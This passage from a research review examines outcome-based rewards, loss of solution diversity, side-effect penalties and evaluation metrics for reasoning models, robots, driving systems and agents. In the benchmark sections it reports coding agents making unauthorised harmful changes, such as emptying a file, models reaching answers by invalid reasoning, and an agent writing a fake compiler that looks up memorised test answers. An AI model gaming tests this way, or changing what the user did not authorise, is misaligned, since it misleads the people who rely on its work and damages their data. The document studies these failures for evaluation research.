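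d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each type of problem with three related algorithms, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL. As in TIER's training, all three reinforce the answers that score above their group's average. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr.GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Yet Dr.GRPO raised the share of correct answers on all five types of problem.

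Seven leading models from 2026 also relied on very few solutions. On the hardest graph problems in this comparison, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem had the same colouring. If the answers had been spread evenly over the solutions, about 19% of pairs would have matched. On the Python problems, 512 attempts per problem produced an average of between one and four different solutions, out of more than 200.

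These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because the researchers couldn't test the same models before that stage of training. The wording of the problems also contributed. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints from the equation problems, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol found more ways to solve them.

### How an early lead grows

Every correct solution earns the same reward, so the one the policy already produces most often receives the most reinforcement and becomes even more common. d'Aliberti and colleagues credit the mathematical analysis of this "winner-takes-all" effect to Sinha and colleagues and to Lochab and colleagues, and extend that analysis to the solutions in their benchmark.

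The obstacle room shows how it works. Suppose the policy stores one score for each outcome, and an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Raising the scores for left and right by equal amounts would keep the 60:40 split. But the gradient of the success rate with respect to a safe route's score is

probability of that route × probability of failure.

At the start, this is 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 for left and 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064 for right. Left's score rises faster, although both routes earn 1. Following the gradient in very small steps gives these results:

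| Success rate | Left's share of successes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 75% | 0.38 |
| 99.9% | 87% | 0.22 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 0.09 |

The calculation uses exact gradients, so the leading solution's advantage doesn't depend on chance in sampling. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that, in this simplified model, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL on average follow the same path at different speeds. The correct solution that starts out most common eventually ends up with nearly all the probability, unless another starts with exactly the same probability.

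Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can break an exact tie between solutions. A solution that doesn't appear in a group of answers gets no direct reinforcement. With 16 answers per group, a solution with a probability of 5% is missing from 44% of groups, and one with a probability of 2% is missing from 72%. As a solution becomes rarer, there are fewer opportunities for the policy to recover it.

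Larger groups should help, but they made little difference in the one test that d'Aliberti and colleagues ran. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and increased the group size from 16 to 24. Average diversity after training was 0.004 with the smaller groups and 0.008 with the larger ones.

### Near the base policy, but not the nearest

The theorem from Shenfeld and colleagues predicts a 60:40 split in the obstacle room, but the gradient calculation ends with nearly every success on the left. The theorem's learner refits its policy completely to its successes, which would give 60:40 after one round. A gradient step refits the policy only partially and tilts it slightly to the left, and the next step starts from that tilted policy.

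The theorem allows imperfect refits if their errors have a finite sum. Plain gradient steps of a fixed size don't meet this condition in the obstacle room. The error at each step is at least about as large as the failure rate, which after *t* steps is roughly proportional to 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the tilt can keep growing too.

A KL penalty should keep training from dropping some of the equally rewarded solutions, since its optimum preserves the base model's ratios among them. In a small experiment from *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026), two separate ranges of the 100 possible actions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both ranges at every positive penalty strength.

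The protection disappeared when *self-distillation* replaced the reward. In this method, a copy of the model is given one of the model's own correct answers and acts as its teacher. The teacher favours answers similar to the one it was given, which is usually a common one. The policy settled on whichever range it had slightly favoured at the start, whatever the penalty strength. Even the best policy no longer keeps the base ratios under self-distillation, because the teacher's feedback differs between equally correct answers.

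Penalties are less reliable in a network that shares its parameters across many problems. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on artificial problems with several correct actions, using exact expected rewards and exact penalties to remove sampling noise. Penalties on the whole policy still either reduced the success rate or let the split among correct actions drift. The paper's alternative, CoKL, penalises only changes in how the policy divides probability among correct actions. It kept more of the original solutions at a similar success rate, which suggests that much of the loss is avoidable.

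Some policies can't represent the filtered model. A robot that chooses its midpoint from a single bell curve can't use both sides without often hitting the obstacle. As the penalty gets weaker, the best single curve moves to one side. Dymetman argues that language models face a similar problem, because a model can easily memorise one correct answer but has trouble keeping all of them in the right proportions.

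He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which gives nine valid sequences. The policy chooses the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it can't check whether the last symbol matches the first. It can still guarantee a valid sequence by repeating one symbol three times. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences that don't repeat one symbol three times.

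The policy's limitations explain the loss of some of these sequences, but not the final collapse onto 000. A policy that picks any first symbol and repeats it is also always valid, and with suitable probabilities it is closer to the base policy than one that always gives 000. It therefore scores better on the training objective, so the optimiser must have failed to find it. Dymetman found a similar failure in a policy that could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse. He offers his argument about limited policies as a prediction of what tends to happen, without a formal guarantee.

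*RL's Razor* and ModeBench also measure different things. *RL's Razor* measures distance from the base policy and performance on old tasks, neither of which shows how correct answers are divided among solutions. In the last row of the obstacle-room table, the policy goes left in 95% of successful runs, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.56, about half the 1.14 for a policy trained only on the right route. A policy can therefore stay fairly close to the base policy and still lose most of its diversity.

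The training conditions differed too. The ParityMNIST network learned from labels spread over all five correct digits, so probably no digit started with a large lead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one pass through the questions, with 64 answers per group. The ModeBench models made eight passes with 16 answers per group, which gave an early lead more time to grow and rare solutions less chance to appear. None of these studies measured both forgetting and solution diversity in the same training runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

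### Practising every solution equally

To keep rare solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds, up to 16 per problem. The model keeps practising these examples alongside its new attempts, and each example gets equal weight no matter how often the model finds that solution.

Adding this *replay* to Dr.GRPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average diversity by 0.13 and its chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 28 percentage points. Storing several solutions accounts for only part of the benefit. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, a version that stored only the first correct solution to each problem achieved 58% of the gain in diversity, so continuing to practise past successes seems to help a great deal.

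Replay and a KL penalty also favour different mixtures of solutions. The penalty favours the base policy's ratios, which would be 60:40 in the obstacle room, while replay pushes the stored solutions towards equal shares, which would be 50:50.

On the snack problems, the small model started with a diversity of 0.91 and ended at 0.93 with a strong penalty, but at 0.56 with replay. Replay also gave a slightly lower chance of success within eight attempts. On the equation problems, the same penalty reduced that chance to 21%, compared with 82% for replay. A penalty therefore works well if the base policy is already varied and reasonably accurate, but it can hold back a policy that still has a lot to learn.

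d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. After the model had answered, they removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, much like parking a trolley across one route. They compared sets of four correct answers, so that higher accuracy alone couldn't explain a difference. Replay with Dr.GRPO raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by 20 percentage points on the graph problems and 10 on the snack problems. On the equation problems, where replay had barely increased diversity, the gain was only 0.1 points.

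Replay can preserve only the solutions that the model finds. If the robot's base policy took the loop in 0.1% of runs, the loop would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in eight groups of 16 attempts. If it appeared once, the robot would then practise it as often as the left route, even if the designers thought ten steps was too slow.

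## Whether a success condition captures what people want

Suppose ten people in a row take the right-hand route across the obstacle room, although the left-hand route is two steps shorter. Both routes meet the success condition, so a robot trained on an outcome reward learns nothing from their choice.

The detours could be evidence that people care about the vase. If they ignored it and went left 60% of the time, the probability of ten detours in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. If they cared enough about it to go right 90% of the time, the probability would be 35%, which is more than 3,000 times as high. But a habit of keeping right would explain the detours equally well.

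### Damage that nobody listed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns a reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Designers who anticipate this can add the vase to the success condition or penalize breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A reward that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so the robot may cause a lot of damage for a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues expect unlisted side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the environment may already reflect what people want.

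Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, now cause comparable damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content on a second run. One solution also emptied the source file, which the user never asked to change. The original test passed because the merge was correct, and only a separate test for harm detected the loss.

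Across 150 such tasks, four agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, passed the original test 95.1% of the time, but passed without causing the specified harm only 37.0% of the time. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers reworded tasks until a weaker agent caused harm, then picked the best 150 of 1,046 candidates. Human reviewers also judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks invalid.

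*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks that contained deliberate traps. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% made a change the user hadn't authorised. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9%.

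### How side-effect penalties rank the routes

A general penalty for side effects would spare designers from listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their deviation measure, *relative reachability*, is the average over all states *s* of

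max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0).

*R*(*x*, *s*) is high if the agent can get from *x* to *s* quickly. Without discounting, speed doesn't matter and *R* is the probability of ever getting there, so the penalty applies only to irreversible changes. Suppose a state of the obstacle room consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is intact. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. These are half of all states, so the deviation is 0.5.

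*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a set of auxiliary rewards instead of states. For each reward, it compares the best return available after the robot's action with the best available after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, scaled and multiplied by a weight λ. The auxiliary rewards can be random, because breaking a vase affects every reward that depends on the vase. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

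The table ranks the three routes when the only task reward is for reaching the goal. It assumes that the penalty for a broken vase is larger than the penalty for a few extra steps.

| Criterion | If the vase survives | If the left route breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Success condition alone | all tie | all tie |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | all tie | right and loop tie, then left |
| Relative reachability, discounted | left, right, loop | right, loop, left |
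| Attainable utility, low discount factor | left, right, loop | right, loop, left |

The discounted versions favour short routes because each step takes the robot further from some states. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors add a substantial penalty for movement.

Both methods penalise passing close to the vase only through the risk of breaking it. If that risk is 5%, the expected deviation under undiscounted relative reachability is 0.025. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, β must exceed 8 for the right route to score higher than the left. Neither method ranks the loop above the right route, because sharp turns have no lasting effect on the room. Information about people's preferences on such things must therefore come from another source.

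The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the current state with the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When they compared it with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, another agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

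The weight λ is also hard to set. With λ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never finished the task in grid worlds where it had to reach a goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Exact relative reachability is hard to scale because it compares every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single learned auxiliary reward was enough to discourage side effects in larger environments.

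Even a well-tuned penalty can't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and they rely on the reward for the omelette to outweigh the penalty.

### What an intact vase reveals

The room contains evidence about which changes people want to avoid. Suppose a person who walks close to the vase has a 5% chance of breaking it. If 60 of the last 100 people had walked close to it, the chance that it would still be intact would be about 4.6%. An intact vase therefore suggests that people avoid it or take care around it, and a robot can infer this without watching anyone.

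Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. The algorithm assumes that a person acted in the environment for some time before the robot arrived, usually choosing actions that suited them. It accounts for every path that could have led to the current state and searches for the reward that makes this state most likely. The robot then optimises a weighted sum of that reward and the one its designers specified.

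In small grid worlds, the robot avoided a vase that its designers had forgotten to mention. It also picked apples without being told to, after finding a basket that already held some. In another task, it used a battery to keep a toy train running, although its specified reward was only for reaching a door. Relative reachability failed the apple and battery tasks because it gives the robot no reason to pick apples and treats using up a battery as damage.

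However, the robot broke a vase that stood far from Alice's route. Alice would not have broken it on any sensible path, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. The robot avoided this vase when the algorithm allowed for every possible starting point instead of assuming the correct one. These experiments also gave the robot a perfect model of the environment and a hand-written list of relevant features.

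### Detours that express no preference

The same algorithm inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because the usual paths to her door happened to cross them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite inference, in which a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and can reasonably conclude that people avoid the carpet. Both inferences assume that people chose their route with the carpets in mind, which is wrong in the first case.

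The ten detours in the obstacle room could be just as incidental. People may keep right out of habit. Someone pushing a wide trolley may go right because the gap beside the vase is too narrow for the trolley, although the robot would fit. An operator steering the robot remotely may choose the side the camera shows better. A robot that copies the detour would take two unnecessary steps on every run for a reason that doesn't apply to it.

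Copying how people do a task also rules out better solutions that nobody demonstrated, such as the loop if sharp turns are undesirable. Reference matching similarly penalised valid sequences of tool calls that differed from the reference.

Moving the vase to the right-hand side would help separate habit from concern for the vase. People who care about it would switch to the left route, while people acting out of habit would keep going right. Until someone runs that test, the robot can compare the expected loss from each route. If the detour loses 0.2 points, and passing the vase loses 0.5 points only when people care about it, the detour is worthwhile when the chance that they care is above 40%.

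### Right answers from invalid reasoning

In mathematics, a faulty method can produce a correct answer. Someone can simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails on most other fractions. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer, so it would accept this solution. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, so it can catch the error.

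In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training models to solve school-level math problems. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the reinforcement learning model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the imitation model's.

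Using a learned reward model to choose among 96 solutions reduced the first model's figure to 12.4%. The best method that used human judgements of individual steps during reinforcement learning reached 3.8%. These estimates are noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% if one was enough. Rewarding solutions with a model that had learned only from final answers gave 5.5%, because its scores resembled judgements of the steps.

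*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that process supervision produced better reward models than outcome supervision at every amount of training data tested, using step labels from a larger reward model. The paper cautions that correct answers reached by faulty reasoning may be unusually common in its dataset, which would make checking final answers look worse than it is elsewhere.

False positives persist in more capable models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. Some of its solutions contained *miracle steps*, which jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with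 63% of the problems with other kinds of false positive. This fits their suggestion that the model partly remembers answers from its training data.

They also tested leading models of the time on 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had been false positives. Of the correct answers, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 contained invalid reasoning. The researchers chose these problems for their difficulty, so the rates are weak evidence about typical problems.

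Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward that scores each whole solution against a list of requirements for the problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. For a further 21.3% of problems, the model found the correct answer only by invalid reasoning, down from 31.2% with outcome rewards.

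Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, treat whether the checker accepts a solution and whether its reasoning is valid as separate variables, and count different strategies only among solutions that pass both tests. Checking validity affects how to measure a loss of variety. Suppose a model has ten accepted solutions, of which six use one valid method, two use another and two contain the same miracle step. Their diversity is 0.56 on ModeBench's measure. Removing the two invalid solutions lowers it to 0.375, although both valid methods remain.

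They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of reinforcement learning, and every result they could measure showed some loss of valid strategies. The models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of their original effective number of valid strategies. They used a separate model to judge validity and checked its judgements against human labels. They trained each version only once and don't report how often accepted solutions were invalid.

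### Programs that pass tests without working

Developers often judge code by whether it passes automated tests, but a program can pass without doing what they need. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a user would, and required nothing beyond the written specification.

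Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference solution, and 100 points on projects with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably help either.

One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, but some of it may come from ordinary failures to make features work together. Either way, the visible tests overstate how well the program works. Better tests of the outcome revealed the problem without anyone reading the code, but finding a miracle step requires reading the solution.

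### Adding terms, adding checks and asking people

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation, Shah and colleagues' inferred reward and Mang and colleagues' rubric all change the reward. An agent can trade one term against another, so a large enough task reward can still justify breaking a vase. *StructReward* (2026) prevents one such trade by giving credit for reasoning steps only if the final answer is correct:

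0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency).

If each component ranges from 0 to 1, a wrong answer gets at most 0.10 and a correct one can get up to 1.21. But the step score measures overlap with a reference solution, so a valid alternative method may score lower. *VeriGate* (2026) also makes credit for steps depend on the outcome check, because learned judges of reasoning can be biased and models can learn to exploit them.

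Other remedies add checks. *VeriHarm-Bench* tests for a specified harm, *SpecBench* tests combinations of features, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares every change with a list of authorised ones. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks individual steps with a program instead of a learned judge. If a check is a strict requirement, no amount of task reward can make up for failing it. But a list of forbidden changes covers only those someone anticipated, and a ban on all irreversible changes would rule out ones the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

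People can also compare two successful runs and say which they prefer. They might choose the right route over the left because it keeps away from the vase, or the loop because it has no sharp turns, even if nobody had written down either concern. But they can judge only what they see, and someone shown a correctly merged file might not notice that the other file is now empty. Krakovna and colleagues also doubt that an agent would reliably learn a general rule against side effects from human feedback, because that would depend on the variety of situations in which it received feedback.

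## Measuring whether a policy achieves the task

Suppose the designers of the obstacle room count a run as a success if the robot reaches the goal without touching the obstacle. This condition may leave out things people care about, but the designers still need to know how often a policy meets it. A quick check that doesn't require running the robot is *held-out action error*, the average distance between a policy's actions and those in demonstrations kept out of training. The table compares this error with the success rate, using held-out demonstrations that split 60:40 between left and right.

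| Policy | Squared error at the midpoint | Absolute error (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the demonstrations (−0.2 m) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Always left | 1.6 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Left 60%, right 40% | 1.92 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Always right | 2.4 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Always the loop | 5.8 | 2.2 | 100% |

The policy that always crashes has the lowest squared error and the safe loop has the highest, even though the crashing policy has the worst success rate and the others tie. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators has twice the squared error of the crashing policy, because in 48% of comparisons it takes the opposite side from the recording, which puts it 2 m away. By absolute error, the left route is best, but the crashing policy still beats the right route and the loop.

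### Held-out error on a real robot arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well held-out error predicts success on a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, and two models pretrained on other data (SmolVLA and π0.5) using 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. He scored 82 trained checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the arm. He also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on *trimmed* demonstrations, which left out the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved.

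More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate for every policy. ACT, for example, went from 1 success in 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. To test whether the error gave any information about success beyond the number of demonstrations, Cowling simulated the correlation that would appear if success depended only on that number. He also compared checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

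| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation at equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns of numbers are nearly the same, and none of the correlations at equal data differs reliably from zero. Held-out error therefore predicted success about as well as the number of demonstrations did. The equal-data comparison could have missed a modest relationship, though, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their measured success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

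Comparing policies by their error was misleading. Among the five versions trained on 200 demonstrations, error and success had a correlation of +0.90, so the versions with lower error generally did worse on the robot. With only five versions, a correlation this high would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

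Cowling cites a related problem from the robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues (2021), in which choosing a checkpoint by validation loss could mean performance 50 to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. Validation loss is the training objective calculated on held-out demonstrations. For a diffusion policy, it measures how well the network repairs corrupted actions, not the error in the actions it finally produces. In Cowling's study, this loss rose to between 2.8 and 5.3 times its initial value for Diffusion Policy, while the action error at 200 demonstrations fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of its planned training.

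### Failures that demonstrations cannot contain

The most common failure in Cowling's study was that the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of rollouts with the untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with the trimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

Untrimmed recordings make staying still look like good behaviour. They begin before the demonstrator moves, so the correct prediction for those first frames is to stay still, and a policy that predicts this scores well on them. On the robot, staying still leads to another observation of an arm at rest, and the policy stays still again.

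Removing the idle moments from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The trimmed policies had slightly higher held-out errors, but Cowling scored them on different frames from the untrimmed policies, so the errors aren't directly comparable. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy also started more often under brighter light, in 16 of 50 rollouts compared with 2 of 50 in the dim light of the main tests.

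Held-out error was a more useful predictor of success once the arm started. Among the SmolVLA rollouts that started, the correlation between error and success was −0.81. This figure pools checkpoints trained on different amounts of data, so the amount of data may again explain much of it. A comparison with π0.5 at 200 demonstrations is more convincing. SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts that started. Their overall success rates were 38% and 73%, and almost all of that difference came from SmolVLA's failures to start.

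### Which gaps come from having several solutions

Mode averaging explains the crashing policy's low error in the obstacle room, but not the inverted ranking on the robot arm. Cowling notes that a policy that samples one of several plausible motions can be penalized when the demonstrator chose another, whereas a policy that averages them is not. This would make Diffusion Policy's error too high and ACT's too low, but Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and ACT the highest.

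Differing *scoring horizons* better explain part of the inversion. Cowling scored each policy over the steps it would carry out before its next observation: 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse further into the future. If the error grew by one unit per step, two equally accurate policies would have average errors of 12.5 over 24 steps and 50.5 over 100 steps. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 had the same horizon, and failures to start account for most of the difference between them.

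A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, which can lead to more mistakes. These *compounding errors* can occur even in a task with only one solution. Held-out error can't detect them because every held-out observation comes from a demonstrator's run. The failures to start involve the same kind of feedback, but the arm gets stuck instead of drifting away. Cowling didn't measure compounding errors separately, so the study doesn't show how many of the other failures they caused.

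### One recorded path among many

A driving log shows only what one driver did in each scene. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched for other acceptable paths by smoothly stretching and bending the recorded one. It simulated each new path and kept those that scored at least 0.95 out of 1, passed checks on collisions, comfort and staying on the road, and differed from the other kept paths by at least 25 cm on average. The search produced 2.61 million paths across 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene. Many of these are probably small variations on the driver's choice rather than different strategies, and the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. *Displacement error*, the average distance from the recorded path, would still penalize all of them.

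Displacement error is also a poor guide to how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares displacement error with published results from Bench2Drive, a *closed-loop* simulation in which the system controls the car and other road users react. Of the seven systems compared, UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.9, with a higher error of 0.92. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation calculated from its table is −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value differs reliably from zero.

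NAVSIM, a faster test, simulates a single four-second plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. Its score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each component lies between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't include distance from the recorded path, so a different route can get the maximum score. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score.

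The two tests still ranked some systems differently. SafeDrive was third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also state that the closed-loop protocol used for this comparison scores slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain. The comparison also relies on results from several papers, which may have used different versions of the same system.

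A driving policy can fail without choosing a different route from the human driver. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that one system's plans were closer to the human path in its collision runs (median distance 1.2 m) than in its completed runs (2.0 m). The runs covered different situations, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Smoothing each plan while keeping its endpoint fixed changed the average distance from the human path by only 3 cm for each of two systems, but raised their closed-loop scores from 23.1 to 39.6 and from 27.8 to 37.3. The original plans contained abrupt movements that the car's controller couldn't follow well.

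A closed-loop test can still favour the recorded route. AlpaSim, another simulator in the same study, gives credit for a scene only if the car stays within a 4 m corridor around that route, so a car that safely takes another street would fail. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends pairing at least one test based on real logs with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

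### Scoring against several rated paths

People can also rate several possible paths for the same scene. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for a Waymo dataset of 4,021 short driving segments, chosen for rare situations such as animals or furniture on the road. For each situation, trained raters chose three different five-second paths from a small set of candidates and scored each from 0 to 10, taking off points for problems such as danger, illegal driving and unnecessary braking. At least one of the three had to be a good choice.

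The *rater feedback score* compares a system's plan with all three paths, three and five seconds ahead. Each path contributes

rating × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0),

where *d* is the plan's distance from the path divided by the allowed distance. The formula uses whichever is larger, the sideways or the lengthwise value of *d*. At speeds of at least 11 m/s, the allowed sideways distance is 1 m after three seconds and 1.8 m after five. The score takes the best of the three contributions at each time, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

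Suppose a plan stays 1.5 m to the side of a path rated 10, with no other rated path nearby. After three seconds, *d* is 1.5 and the contribution is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. After five seconds, the plan is within the allowed distance, so the contribution is the full 10. The plan's score is 6.6.

This method gives credit for more than one good route and can penalise a plan that averages two of them. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the rated paths either followed the lane or changed lanes, and a plan that sped through the space between them got the minimum score of 4. However, a good route that the raters didn't include would also get 4. The gentle loop, for example, would get 4 if the raters had scored only the two common routes and a crash. An exact copy of a path they rated 2 would also get 4.

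Across 19 systems submitted to the dataset's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found that displacement error and the rater feedback score were only loosely related. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM showed the opposite. Researchers still use the score, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) includes hidden-test results of 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published ones. Some systems also train on the score. Poutine used it as its reward and reached 7.986, so researchers would need a separate test to show how much of its advantage carries over to actual driving.

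Another way to check a driving metric is to see whether it agrees with people's choices between two paths. *DriveJudge* (2026) does this with 862 pairs, using labels that GPT-4 produced and people then verified. *DriveJudge* excludes pairs with no clear preference, so the test doesn't show how a metric handles two equally good paths.

### Grading language agents by steps or by results

Language agents that use websites, phones or software tools raise the same problem. An evaluator can compare each action with a reference sequence or check whether the agent completed the task. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) did both for 90 web tasks. In the offline test, an agent succeeded only if every action matched the reference. In the online test, the agent used live websites and a person judged whether it had finished the task.

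| Agent | Every step matched the reference (%) | Completed the task online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4V, choosing page elements from a list | 3.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4V, with a person locating the page elements | 13.3 | 51.1 |

These models are old, but the gap between the two tests is large. GPT-4V matched the reference on 3 tasks but completed 34. FLAN-T5-XL beat GPT-4 offline and lost to it online, though this reversal depends on differences of only three or four tasks.

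Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to tasks that have several workable plans when the reference contains only one. But an agent on a live website can also recover from a mistake, while a single wrong step fails the whole task offline. *UItron* (2025) likewise reports higher scores online than offline for the same phone agent. These comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from valid alternatives and how much from recovery.

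Offline scores also depend on the history that the evaluator gives the agent. Offline tests usually show the agent the reference actions up to the current step, even if it would have done something else. *UI-S1* (2025) instead keeps the agent's own earlier outputs in the history. Scores from this method accounted for 93% of the variation in success on AndroidWorld, an online phone benchmark, compared with 47% for a standard offline test. The comparison used different benchmarks, so the history may not be the only reason for the improvement. *MobiBench* (2025) accepts several valid actions at each step, but only those its annotators included.

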